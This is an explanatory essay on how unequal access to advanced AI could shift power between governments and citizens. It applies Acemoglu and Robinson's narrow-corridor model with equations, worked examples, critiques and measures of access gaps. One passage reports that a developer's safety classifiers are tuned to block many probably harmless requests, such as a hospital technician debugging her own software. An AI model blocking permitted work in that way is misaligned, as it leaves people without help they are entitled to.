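# How unequal access to advanced AI could shift power between states and citizens

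## The question and the ideas it rests on

Access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is unequal when some people or organisations can use far more capable systems than others can. Governments and citizens both use such systems, and each has some power over the other. Governments tax, police and regulate citizens, who can vote governments out, sue them, go on strike, leak their secrets to newspapers and sometimes ignore them. If one side gets much better AI, it may gain power relative to the other.

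Unequal access to advanced AI raises two opposite fears. A government with much stronger AI than its citizens might escape their control, because it could track every opponent and run its offices with fewer employees who might object to an order. Or citizens, firms and criminals with strong AI might escape the government's control by hiding income, breaking into public systems or sending agencies more paperwork than officials can read. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) treats both fears within one theory. Anyone deciding who may use a powerful model faces conflicting remedies, because wider public access eases the first fear but heightens the second. A given gap may also cause neither harm, since governments have long had better satellites and codebreakers than their citizens, and many still lose elections.

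### The basic terms

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory, which includes taxing, administering, policing and defending it. For example, a town has state capacity if it can raise its property tax, send each house the right bill and collect from most owners. In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2022), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson use tax revenue as a simple measure of state capacity. Revenue ranges from nearly half of national income in western and northern Europe to less than a tenth in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa.

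Societal capacity is citizens' ability to organise, act together and resist or steer the state. Neighbours angry about a road planned through their park have some of it if they find one another, agree on a demand and fill the council meeting, but none if they never learn of each other. Acemoglu and Robinson borrow here from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources and found groups helpless when their members could not communicate or build trust. A government that reads everyone's messages could damage both communication and trust.

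A check is anything that can stop, delay, expose or punish a use of state power. A judge who orders the police to release a prisoner is a check, and so is a reporter with a leaked memo or a clerk who delays a form. Some checks are not written into law. For example, police forces do not follow everybody, partly because they do not have enough officers. AI could remove that check without a vote in parliament, by letting them watch people with fewer officers.

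The capability gap is the difference between what one party can do with its AI and what another can do with its own. For example, a tax office's system might compare a shopkeeper's return overnight with her bank records and her suppliers' accounts, while her own assistant can check her sums and draft an appeal. This gap would exist even if both sides used the same model, because the office has the data. However, a lead in capability does not automatically give a party more power. Bullock and colleagues describe a field trial in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department then followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

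Diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from its first holders to firms, groups and individuals. Machine translation spread from research laboratories to companies and then became a free feature on phones. Diffusion closes some gaps but can open others, for example if criminals adopt a tool faster than the police do.

### Why liberty takes a strong state and a strong society

Most of the theory comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). The book starts from a definition of liberty, quoted in MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, under which people must be "free from violence, intimidation, and other demeaning acts". Landlords, gangs, clans and neighbours can dominate a person, and only a state with real capacity can reliably stop them. Without such a state, communities often keep the peace through custom, but this imposes strict rules about how everyone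 must live, which the book calls the "cage of norms". A state strong enough to stop a gang can also dominate people itself, so they need the capacity to organise and push back against it.

In *Nobel Laureate*, a speech to the Atlantic Council, Acemoglu (2024) argues that neither a clever constitution nor the right institutional guardrails are enough on their own, because somebody has to defend them. Likewise, how well a law against government misuse of AI works depends largely on whether people outside the government can notice violations and challenge them.

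The contest between state and society has three long-run outcomes. In a despotic state, the state dominates society. In a weak state, society dominates and little state capacity develops. In an inclusive state, both grow strong. The book calls these the Despotic, Absent and Shackled Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state. The narrow corridor is the range in which state and society are close enough in strength for liberty to last. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the outcomes with three European histories.

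Prussia took the despotic path. In 1653 its ruler, Frederick William, negotiated a grant of 530,000 thalers over six years from the Estates, the assemblies that had to agree to taxes. He also won the right to collect the money himself, which let him build a bureaucracy. He then taxed without consent, stripped the Estates of their militias and had leading opponents intimidated or arrested. By 1659 the Estates had retreated to local business. Their initial concession had looked administrative, and they lost the power to refuse taxes only afterwards.

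In Montenegro the clans were stronger than the state. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853 they revolted, and in 1860 a member of one of the rebel clans assassinated him. In Switzerland the two sides were more evenly matched. Three cantons swore an oath of mutual help in 1291 and agreed to accept no judge who had bought his office or came from outside. Centuries of conflict with local lords and the Habsburg dukes followed, and produced a capable state that answered to its people.

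Acemoglu gives two reasons why the state and its citizens can both gain power inside the corridor. The first is rivalry, in which citizens organise harder to keep control of the state as it grows stronger. The second is cooperation, in which people accept higher taxes and let agencies collect more information about them if they are confident that no politician can steal the money or misuse the files. Acemoglu and Robinson call the race between state and society the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place. According to a review of their book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the state's power must keep growing to meet popular demands, and society's power must keep growing to hold the state in check.

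Acemoglu and Robinson draw from this the surprising prediction that inclusive states end up with more capacity than despotic ones, because a ruler who already dominates society has less reason to build more capacity. They put tax revenue in 1860 at 5 per cent of national income in Prussia and about 10 per cent in Switzerland. The Swiss figure is shaky because central government revenue was only 1.8 per cent and they found no historical figures for the cantons. They estimated the rest by working backwards from international statistics that begin in 1965.

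Their claim that the same push can have opposite effects is more important for judging AI. War and the threat of it united the Swiss cantons and moved them into the corridor. In their reading, the Thirty Years War pushed Prussia out of it, and constant fighting with the Ottomans barely changed Montenegro's position. If that is right, no capability gap has a fixed political effect. A system that made tax collection easy might have rescued a state like Montenegro's, but it might also have freed a ruler like Prussia's Frederick William from the last assembly able to refuse him money.

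The corridor is hard to measure, though. The book plots no country's path, and Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, had four language models score twelve countries decade by decade. Most landed roughly where the book puts them, with Britain inside the corridor and China and Iran on the despotic side. Zambia also landed inside, although Songhori had marked it in advance as a state that exists mainly on paper. The models' estimates of period-to-period changes in society's power agreed moderately with V-Dem, an index compiled by experts, for some countries, including China, where the correlation was 0.66 (1 would be perfect agreement). For changes in the state's power, the correlation was near zero in most countries, partly because the V-Dem series Songhori used tracks only control of territory, which hardly changes in settled states. V-Dem was also very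 probably in the models' training data, so even the agreement is weak evidence that their scores are accurate. The corridor helps in reasoning about the direction a country is moving, but not in fixing its exact position.

### The corridor applied to artificial general intelligence

Bullock and colleagues ask what would happen to the corridor if developers built artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual work.

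They see two ways for a free society to fail. One is despotism, which becomes easier as surveillance takes less labor. Today people usually review security footage after a crime, but an AI system could monitor all of it continuously. Enforcement would become stricter and would reach areas that officials now leave alone. Their example is a 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police officers often let people do this, but the regulator could see every instance in the software. Many laws depend on this sort of leniency and would become oppressive if officials noticed every violation.

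Bullock and colleagues call the opposite failure, the weak state, the absent Leviathan. It happens if AGI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than among government offices. They discuss it in terms of legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how far a state can see and record what its people do. People with AGI could set up financial structures and false identities that officials can't understand. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also generate more activity than any agency can follow, even if nobody is trying to hide. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race between those who want society to be legible and those who want to stay opaque. They don't say which side would win, though the direction in which a country leaves the corridor depends heavily on the outcome.

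They then examine how AGI could affect government at three levels. At the level of single decisions, software replaces or assists the official who decides a case. The US tax agency already uses a simple automated program to audit people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because those returns are easy to check by rule. As a result, poor claimants face high audit rates. A more capable system could consider a claimant's circumstances and also work through the complicated returns of the rich. The worry is accountability, because nobody can punish an AI system as they would an official. One model used by many agencies could also repeat a harmful decision in all of them.

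Government agencies whose staff have some discretion could become what scholars of public administration call system-level bureaucracies, in which central software decides cases and few officials ever meet a citizen. Bullock and colleagues argue that unless someone deliberately builds in decentralised control, a handful of people will end up making the decisions, which they consider incompatible with a free society. The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, because when a minister needs ten thousand officials to carry out a policy, any of them might balk. The paper leaves open how often officials actually balk.

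The level of democratic input covers voting, consultation and other ways citizens set a government's goals. One idea discussed at this level is "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could give opinions or even vote on their behalf. An agency could then hear from millions of people on a dull regulation that almost nobody now has time to read. But whoever trains the twins could bias the results, the twins may be wrong about people's views, and citizens who hand over their political voice may lose something even if the twins are accurate.

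The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not test it. It has no data on a country that moved along the corridor because of AI, no formal model, and no estimate of how large a gap would have to be before it did damage. It draws its support from historical comparisons, such as the printing press and the rise of factory work, and from studies of weaker systems. The argument also relies heavily on the term "non-state actors", which covers a residents' association, an insurgent group and a corporation with its own data centres, although these would have very different effects on a state.

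### Other gaps, and the firms in the middle

The gap in AI access between a state and its citizens is different from the gap between countries. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) covers the gap between countries, and warns that shortfalls in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality could leave developing countries behind. Even in a country that is far behind others, the government can be far ahead of its citizens. Acemoglu notes that Chinese exports of surveillance technology are growing, so a government without an AI industry can buy this advantage. Citizens can also be ahead of their government, if they use a good foreign model on their phones while their ministries still work on paper.

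Gaps between companies have a less direct effect. If several companies sell models of similar quality, a government or citizen turned away by one can go to another. If one company is well ahead, its choice of customers starts to determine how large the gap between state and citizens is.

The original theory has two players, civil society and the elite that controls the state. An AI firm that can supply either of them, or refuse both, fits neither role well, so AI firms are a separate player. Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, stresses that the leading companies hold most of the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge of their weaknesses. US private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal adds that such firms could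 cut off a weaker state from models or computing power in a dispute over tax.

In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, even as Claude was supporting US military operations in Iran. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, thinks the issue was who controls security capabilities that private companies build and run, and that most commentators misread it as a quarrel about ethics. In the terms used above, Anthropic was trying to act as a check on the state, but one that voters did not choose and cannot remove. Stanger (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole industry in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, arguing that a small number of private firms are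 writing the rules of a new political order without involving citizens.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and count some AI systems as a fourth actor beside people, the state and enterprises. They are describing the systems' effects and do not claim that AI is a person. An AI that escapes all its users' control is a separate problem, but a question about access concerns differences between users, so three parties are enough.

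### The order of the assessment

Anyone judging a particular gap in AI access must first model the contest between state and citizens, because the effect of a gap depends on where a country starts. Equations can locate the boundaries between different outcomes more precisely than words can. The next step is to measure which models the government, firms and the public can each use, and how long a lead lasts before the technology spreads.

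The next step is to examine the checks on state power one at a time, since one can fail while another holds. A state may still need its citizens' taxes and labour. Officials and soldiers may still be able to refuse an order, and citizens may still be able to organise under surveillance. Courts, legislatures and auditors may or may not keep up with an executive that uses AI to act faster. The opposite risk, that wide access would weaken the state, then needs to be tested against evidence in the same way. The choice of who gets access, and on what terms, has to wait for both sets of results, because a restriction that keeps a dangerous tool from criminals usually keeps it from everyone else outside the government too.

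## Modelling the contest between state and society

Acemoglu and Robinson first wrote their theory as equations in a 2017 working paper, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, and published the finished model in the *American Political Science Review*. Using the equations, a reader can calculate how far ahead the state or society can get in an imaginary country before the other stops competing, which the phrase "balance of power" doesn't specify. The reader can also calculate the effect of a sudden gain on one side.

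### Two players and a gap

The model has two players. The elite controls the state, and society is everybody else, acting as one. Society's capacity is x and the state's is s, and both lie between 0 and 1. At every moment each player decides how much to invest in its own capacity. For example, the state might survey land for a property tax, and society might found a union. Capacity wears out at a steady rate d, so a player that stops investing loses capacity.

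The two sides also fight over the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The state wins if s is at least as large as x plus a random number representing luck and other unforeseeable factors. The state's chance of winning is therefore H(s − x), where H is the cumulative distribution of the random number, and society's chance is H(x − s). These chances depend only on the gap between s and x, so a state at 0.9 facing a society at 0.7 has the same chance of winning as a state at 0.3 facing a society at 0.1.

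A player below a threshold g faces an extra cost of g − x (or g − s) for each unit it invests. Acemoglu and Robinson explain this with Britain's excise tax. The government had to train, pay, monitor and station officers all over the country before the system worked, but expanding it afterwards was cheaper. For society, they draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who traced how British protest between 1758 and 1833 moved from local quarrels to national campaigns run by associations and clubs. An association that already exists can start its next campaign more easily.

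Now let h be the slope of H, meaning how much a little extra capacity adds to a player's chance of winning, and let c′(i) be the cost of the last unit when a player invests i. A player keeps investing until the last unit costs as much as it adds. For society this gives h(x − s) = c′(i) + max{g − x, 0}. Solving for i and subtracting wear gives the speed at which society's capacity changes:

dx/dt = max{(c′)⁻¹(h(x − s) − max{g − x, 0}), 0} − d

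It is easiest to read from the inside out. Take the benefit h, subtract the penalty for being below the threshold, and find the investment whose marginal cost equals what is left, which is the job of (c′)⁻¹. Investment can't be negative, so the outer "max" replaces anything below zero with zero. Then subtract the wear. The state's equation is the twin:

ds/dt = max{(c′)⁻¹(h(s − x) − max{g − s, 0}), 0} − d

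The theory depends on the shape of h, which Acemoglu and Robinson assume peaks when the two sides are level and falls equally in both directions. If two football clubs competing for a league title are level, one more good player might decide the season, so both spend heavily. If one club is far ahead, another signing changes little for either, so both can save their money. Economists call this the discouragement effect, and it applies to the leader as well as the side that is behind. Acemoglu and Robinson show that it also holds when the contest depends on the ratio of the two capacities instead of the difference, though in some versions only once the gap is wide enough.

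The discouragement effect and the threshold together produce three stable outcomes. In the inclusive state, both sides end at 1. In the despotic state, society ends at 0 and the state ends between g and 1. In the weak state, the state ends at 0 and society ends between g and 1. The despotic state stops short of 1 because its ruler has no rival left and invests only enough to replace what wears out.

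### A worked example

In a numerical example, h(z) = (15/16)(1 − z²)² for any gap z between −1 and 1, and both sides have a threshold g of 0.35, wear d of 0.3 and a marginal cost of 0.2 + i, where i is investment. Each side must invest 0.3 to maintain its strength, which brings its marginal cost to 0.5. When both are above the threshold, both therefore grow if h is greater than 0.5. This requires (1 − z²)² to exceed 0.533, so the gap must be under about 0.52. At that gap, the stronger side wins about 91 per cent of conflicts.

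Equal costs are a simplification. The paper's assumptions rule out exactly equal marginal costs at d to avoid knife-edge cases. In this example, two sides exactly at the limiting gap would stay there forever. Acemoglu and Robinson use equal costs in their simulated figure, though, and nothing below depends on the gap being exactly at that limit.

If society starts at 0.45 and the state at 0.6, the gap is 0.15 and h is 0.896. Each side invests 0.696, so each grows by about 0.396 per unit of time. The gap stays the same until the state reaches 1. The state then stays at 1 while society catches up.

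If the state starts with an extra 0.4, it stands at 1 and the gap is 0.55. This lowers h to 0.456, and each side invests only 0.256, less than the 0.3 that wears out. Both begin to shrink, slowly at first. When society falls below 0.35, it starts to incur the penalty, soon stops investing, and shrinks to 0. The state then declines to about 0.52, where h(s) equals 0.5. The ruler now faces no opposition, but the state has less capacity than it had before the extra 0.4.

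The state's gain does lasting harm only if it passes a threshold. Had the state gained 0.36 instead of 0.4, both sides would still have reached 1. If society gains 0.1 at the same moment as the state gains its 0.4, the gap is 0.45 and both again reach 1. A little over 0.03 would have been enough for society. Once the despotic state has settled, society needs a sudden gain of about 0.2 to recover, around six times as much. This fits one of the paper's testable predictions, that a country finds it harder to become inclusive the longer it has been on the despotic path.

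Adding the same 0.4 to the state can also prevent its collapse. If society starts at 0.7 and the state at 0.1, the gap is 0.6 and the state is far below its threshold, so it falls to 0 and society settles near 0.52. Adding 0.4 to the state narrows the gap to 0.2, and both then grow to 1.

All of this assumes that each generation cares only about the conflict in its own lifetime. Acemoglu and Robinson also solve the model for players who look ahead. If the players are impatient enough, all three outcomes remain possible. If they are patient enough, every country ends up inclusive, wherever it started. A patient society that is behind still has a reason to invest, because organising today will help in later conflicts. Acemoglu and Robinson think impatience is realistic, since ruling families die out and states lose wars. Still, the model predicts despotic and weak states only if people don't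 plan far ahead, so how well citizens foresee a loss of power could matter as much as the size of the gap.

### Where AI could enter the equations

Acemoglu and Robinson do not apply this model to AI. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI governance, observes that Acemoglu's recent work treats AI mainly as a factor of production, which replaces workers in some tasks, helps them in others and creates new ones. He came closer to the subject in July 2026 in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. He worried that large language models have a "centralizing element" that is bad for a liberal society, which needs decentralisation. Cowen objected that cheap open models were close behind the best ones. Acemoglu gave a probability of about 30 per cent that competition will take profits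 away from the companies that build the leading models, but said he was making the number up. He didn't connect any of this to x and s, so applying the model to AI here is an extension that Acemoglu and Robinson may not agree with.

AI could change the contest in at least four ways. The table starts from the numbers in the worked example and changes one thing at a time.

| What AI changes | Society and state at the start | Outcome without the change | Outcome with the change |
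|---|---|---|---|
| The state gains 0.4 at once | 0.45 and 0.60 | Both reach 1 | Society 0, state 0.52 |
| The fixed part of the state's marginal cost falls from 0.20 to 0.16 | 0.40 and 0.88 | Both reach 1 | Society 0, state 0.55 |
| Society's threshold falls from 0.35 to 0.31 | 0.31 and 0.80 | Society 0, state 0.52 | Both reach 1 |
| The random part of a conflict shrinks from ±1 to ±0.6 | 0.45 and 0.90 | Both reach 1 | Society 0, state 0.40 |

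A tax office might get a one-off jump in capacity by running a new model on records it already holds. Cheaper investment acts more slowly and is harder to notice. In the second row, the state pulls away from society by only 0.04 per unit of time, and society's capacity grows for a while before it falls, so citizens who watched only their own strength would see the danger late. The same cut in cost does not harm a country that starts at 0.45 and 0.60.

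A lower threshold helps whichever side is below it. AI might lower the threshold for society by drafting a constitution for a tenants' association, finding likely members and translating its leaflets. AI could also lower the threshold for a weak government that has never managed to staff a tax office, which would move the country towards the corridor from the other side.

In the last row, neither side gains any capacity, but both can better predict who would win, for example because the police can forecast how many people will turn up to a protest. Evenly matched rivals then invest more, because a small lead improves their chances more. But the side that is behind gives up sooner, and the widest gap that both can survive falls from 0.52 to about 0.40. So a forecasting system could push a country out of the corridor even if nobody used it to arrest anyone.

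AI may also make the country richer, which would have the opposite effect. If the income at stake doubled and nothing else changed, the safe gap in this example would widen to about 0.70, because both sides would have more to fight for.

The assumption that matters most for AI is probably the limit of 1 on each side's capacity. In the example, a country in which both sides have reached 1 is very safe, because the state can't rise any further and society would have to lose more than half its capacity before decline set in. Suppose AI raised the state's limit but not society's, and also cut the state's cost of building capacity to 0.16. The state would start growing again. When the gap passed 0.52, society would stop replacing capacity as it wore out, and its capacity would fall to 0. If society's cost fell to the same level as the state's, society would stay at 1. On this reading, an old democracy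 has no special protection, and its safety depends on whether citizens' tools get cheaper as fast as the government's.

None of these numbers comes from data, and the size of real capability gaps would have to be measured. Nobody knows whether a real AI system is worth 0.4 to a government or 0.004, and a lead in AI capability produces a lead in s only if officials act on the system's output.

### What the two players leave out

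Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, praised the book's sweep but thought it left many questions open. He wanted it to examine what goes on inside both "state" and "society", and to deal with historical examples that count against its argument. Wang, in *State-in-Society 2.0*, makes a similar complaint about three recent books, including this one. In many countries the boundary between state and society is blurred. Officials' interests vary with their families and friends, and local notables often carry out the state's work. A company that runs a police database is a current example, because it is a private business that also helps the state keep track of people.

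The model can represent the decisions of an AI firm that sells to both sides only as changes in the two players' costs, as if nobody had chosen them. Societal capacity is also as broad a category as Bullock and colleagues' "non-state actors". A union that can win a strike and a gang that can keep the police out of a neighbourhood both count towards x.

The model also oversimplifies the prize by giving everything to one side and nothing to the other. A real government can lose a court case over surveillance and win a vote on taxes in the same month, and neither result determines the other. With a single prize, the model cannot represent a country where the courts still work but the press has collapsed.

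Wang's review also describes a rival to Acemoglu and Robinson's view that society's strength lies in its ability to act together. The political scientist David Stasavage argues that it lies in knowing things the state doesn't. Medieval European rulers could not tell how much their subjects produced, so they had to call councils and bargain over taxes. China's early bureaucracy could measure output, so its emperors had much less need to do so. If Stasavage is right, an AI system that accurately estimated every household's income would weaken citizens even if their ability to organise stayed the same. The model would miss this effect. It also omits the state's need for citizens' labour, taxes and military service, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) treats as a source of pressure on governments and which needs a separate test.

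*Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025), a commentary on Acemoglu's work, questions how anyone could observe and measure the Red Queen effect, and whether the perpetual struggle might sometimes erode democracy. In the equations, the struggle can't do so, because evenly matched sides always build each other up. The book has a counterexample in Weimar Germany, where, as Wang summarises it, state and society each tried to destroy the other and the country fell out of the corridor. Large landowners had the most to fear from democracy, since others could easily take their land. Acemoglu seems aware of the difficulty. In a 2019 interview, also on Conversations with Tyler, he said the race adds to both sides' capacity as long as the competition doesn't become destructive. The equations don't include that condition, and whether AI makes political conflict more destructive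 is a separate question from whether it widens the gap between state and society.

*Populism and the 'Narrow Corridor' of Liberty and Justice*, from the British economic research institute NIESR, defends the corridor model. It reports that the game theorist Ken Binmore's work on cooperation supports the idea that social contracts of this kind can last. It treats populism as the main danger, because movements that claim to speak directly for the people can overwhelm a multi-party system, but allows that populism may also act as a wake-up call for democracy.

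Surdea-Hernea (2021), in *Book review*, pointed out that the book treats the struggle between state and society as the explanation for everything without specifying an explicit causal relationship. This is fair about the book, but the equations do specify one, in which the gap between state and society changes the return on investing and investment changes the gap. It is harder to say whether that is the true cause, because other mechanisms can produce a similar pattern. *The Narrow Corridor of Stable Solutions in an Extended Osipov–Lanchester Model* (2025), for example, finds a corridor using equations originally written to describe armies wearing each other down. Its corridor is the region where the state is "inclusive" and society is "patriotic". The result is autocracy if the state isn't inclusive and anarchy if society isn't patriotic. The model is deliberately minimal and isn't calibrated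 to real countries, but it does suggest that finding countries in a corridor wouldn't show that the discouragement effect put them there.

Wang also criticises the model for giving too much weight to initial conditions. In the model, a country's starting point determines its path unless something diverts it, and Wang finds the account of China as continuously dominated by the state since the Qin dynasty too simple. In 2019 Cowen asked Acemoglu what first puts a country in the corridor. Acemoglu said it needs a society already used to taking part in politics and some working state institutions. Early medieval Europe had both, in the Franks' assemblies and the remains of Roman administration. Byzantium had a well-organised state but no tradition of assemblies, and liberty did not develop there.

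Acemoglu also said he wouldn't be especially good at predicting which African countries would do well, because details, leadership and sudden collapses matter so much. Asked for promising countries, he picked Uruguay and Chile and called Ethiopia "a great example to watch". War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region about a year later. One case proves little, and he had just said that civil wars are very difficult to predict, but it is a reason to distrust anyone who uses the theory to predict when something will happen.

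### How well the history fits

Acemoglu and Robinson chose Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro as cases that resemble each other in most respects. Switzerland and Montenegro both had mountains, herding economies and clans. Switzerland and Brandenburg, the core of the Prussian state, shared the institutions of the Holy Roman Empire. They argue that the important difference was how strong the state was at the start.

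Acemoglu and Robinson judge each country's starting point from a history whose ending they already know. They have no separate measure of the strength of the state (s) and society (x) in 1600, and they say only that it is plausible that Prussia began in or near the region that leads to an inclusive state. Its Estates had considerable powers in many places, but the same fact would have served as evidence for a Swiss outcome if Prussia had turned out like Switzerland. They also treat the Thirty Years War as a push that strengthened the state, but Brandenburg may have lost up to half its people in it. This probably weakened society directly while giving the ruler a reason to build an army, so the case can't isolate the effect of a stronger state.

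The claim that despotic states end up with less capacity rests mostly on tax revenue, and measuring military recruitment instead might reverse the ranking. In 1733 Prussia divided the country into districts of 5,000 households, assigned a regiment to each, and put at least a quarter of its men on the recruitment rolls. Acemoglu and Robinson counter that landowners controlled Prussia's local courts and the government had trouble carrying out many of its policies, while Swiss communes elected their magistrates. Both can be true, since a ruler without rivals may let the courts decay and still keep up the army. If so, the prediction of lower capacity offers little reassurance about AI, because such a ruler would want to maintain surveillance and policing.

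Some other historical evidence supports the idea that rivalry builds capacity. Tilly found that British protest became national in scale as the state's revenue, staff and means of repression grew, which is what one would expect from the Red Queen effect. The paper also cites Anna Grzymala-Busse's finding that states became more capable after communism in Hungary and Poland, where parties competed, than in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, where one party dominated.

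The evidence on discouragement is more mixed, and part of it comes from studies that Acemoglu and Robinson cite for another purpose. Elisabeth Wood's research on El Salvador's civil war found that people joined the insurgency out of moral commitment and defiance of authorities they had long resented, and that defiance led to more collective action. Jocelyn Viterna found that the army's attacks on rural civilians led some of them to take part. These people faced a much stronger opponent, and under the equations they should have given up. Many others in El Salvador did stay at home, but calculating the odds was clearly not the only thing that moved people. A government that used AI to become overwhelmingly powerful might provoke some of the citizens it expected to discourage.

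### Scoring twelve countries with language models

A better test would need to measure the capacity of both state and society over time. Wang noted that social scientists had made progress in measuring state capacity but had no reliable measure of societal capacity. Songhori tried to fill that gap cheaply by having language models score countries on both.

Songhori gave each model a fixed scale from 0 to 10 for the power of the state and another for the power of society, with a description of each band. For every decade in a country's history, the model first listed the events and trends that had strengthened or weakened either side. It then received that list and all the earlier scores in a second prompt, and scored the decade. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Qwen 2.5 72B. The exercise took about 1,600 calls and a few hours on one laptop, and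 cost roughly $15.

Songhori then compared Claude Opus 4.8's scores with those of V-Dem, the expert index. The two agreed closely on society's power in several countries, with rank correlations of 0.89 for China, 0.87 for France, 0.74 for Chile and 0.70 for the United Kingdom. For the United States the correlation was −0.10. Songhori attributes this to V-Dem's scores for American civil society, which were high and nearly constant throughout, leaving almost no variation for the model's scores to match.

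High correlations between levels are easy to get if both series drift upwards for two centuries. Changes from one decade to the next are a harder test. On that test, the correlation for society fell to 0.40 for France, 0.21 for the United Kingdom and 0.17 for Chile, though it rose to 0.26 for the United States. For state power, it was only 0.04 for France, 0.07 for the United Kingdom, 0.13 for Iran and 0.15 for the United States. The other countries range from −0.33 for Lebanon to 0.79 for Somalia, and some of those figures are based on as few as six decades.

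Part of the disagreement comes from how capacity is measured. V-Dem's measure of territorial control puts Iran in the 1880s and the early United States near the top, while the language models scored both as weak states still being built, which seems closer to what Acemoglu and Robinson mean by capacity. So the near-zero figures don't show that the models were wrong about the state, but they leave the models' scores without supporting evidence.

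Songhori also checked whether the four models agreed with one another about the changes. Their overall agreement was about 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed well about Iran but hardly at all about the Indian state, at 0.16. Translating the prompts into French, Chinese, Persian, Spanish or Arabic moved the scores by only 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 10. These small shifts suggest that the wording had little effect, but they are weaker evidence against bias because the models often kept reasoning in English.

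The biggest single moves in the scores that Songhori highlights were sudden jumps in the power of the state, such as those in the American Civil War, China after 1949, Chile's 1973 coup and Iran's 1979 revolution. In Iran, society's power peaked during the revolution and then collapsed as the new government consolidated control. If that is how countries usually leave the corridor, the one-off jump in s is the most realistic of the worked example's four ways to model AI. Chile moved back towards the corridor after its 1990 transition, so such a jump can be reversed.

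However, the scores may partly repeat the book. The scoring prompt tells the model that it is placing a country in the space of *The Narrow Corridor*. In the one exchange that Songhori prints in full, about Britain from 1829 to 1838, Claude writes that Acemoglu and Robinson use this period as a case of movement within the corridor. If a model was trained on the book's assessment of a country, its score for that country is not independent evidence. Songhori also did not check the prediction that separates this theory from its rivals, that state and society both later gain capacity in countries where the gap between them is small, but not where it is large.

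## Measuring the gap in access

Researchers have to measure a capability gap before they can include it in a model like Acemoglu and Robinson's. Outsiders can observe which AI models a ministry, a company or a private citizen can use, from what date, and on what terms. These facts do not fit on one scale, because comparing who has better AI requires five separate measurements.

### Five measurements

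Lead time is how many months earlier one party gets a model than another. If a ministry receives a model in May and the public receives it in July, the ministry has a lead time of two months.

Safeguards are the limits that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, and a developer can lift them for some users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of a single model on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, an older and weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless, so a hospital technician looking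 for a bug in her own software might lose the better model halfway through. The lead time between her and a Glasswing member was zero days, because both versions came out on the same day. But she could use almost none of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, where Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts.

Computing power determines how much work someone can get out of a model. A tax office that can afford a million runs can check every return in the country, while a taxpayer with the same model checks one. When Fable 5 came back after a suspension in the summer, paying subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it for one week, then had to buy credits. In the announcement of its return, Anthropic also promised the US government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

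Private data is data that one party can feed into a model and others cannot, such as tax returns, medical files or intercepted messages. Governments hold a great deal of it but cannot always use it. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a study of the US federal government, lists obstacles that include sensitive records, data rules that differ between agencies, and files that nobody has digitised. Citizens may be reluctant to share their private data with an AI company. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and it admitted that this hurt it with customers. A defence lawyer with confidential papers might well prefer a weaker model that keeps no data.

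Skilled use is how well a party's staff work with the AI they have. The tax department that was slow to act on its model's fraud warnings did poorly on this measure.

A party can lead on one of these and trail on another, as the US government did in April 2026. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reported that Anthropic had let around 50 businesses and organisations test an early version of Mythos. Federal agencies were asking the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees them for the White House, whether they could use it too. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the office said it was looking into the matter. The Pentagon probably had more money and practice than any other department, since it accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts by Vaintrob's figures. But its dispute with Anthropic had gone to court, and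 the company could not take Pentagon contracts in the meantime.

### What the June order gives the government

The government's position on lead time improved on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, although the White House had weakened the order before he signed it. An earlier draft set a voluntary review period of 90 days, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final version cut this to 30.

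Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may give the government a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before they release it to "other trusted partners". The public gets access after those partners, so the government's lead over the public can be longer than the 30 days people often describe. If a developer runs a partner programme for two months, the government can have the model up to three months before ordinary users.

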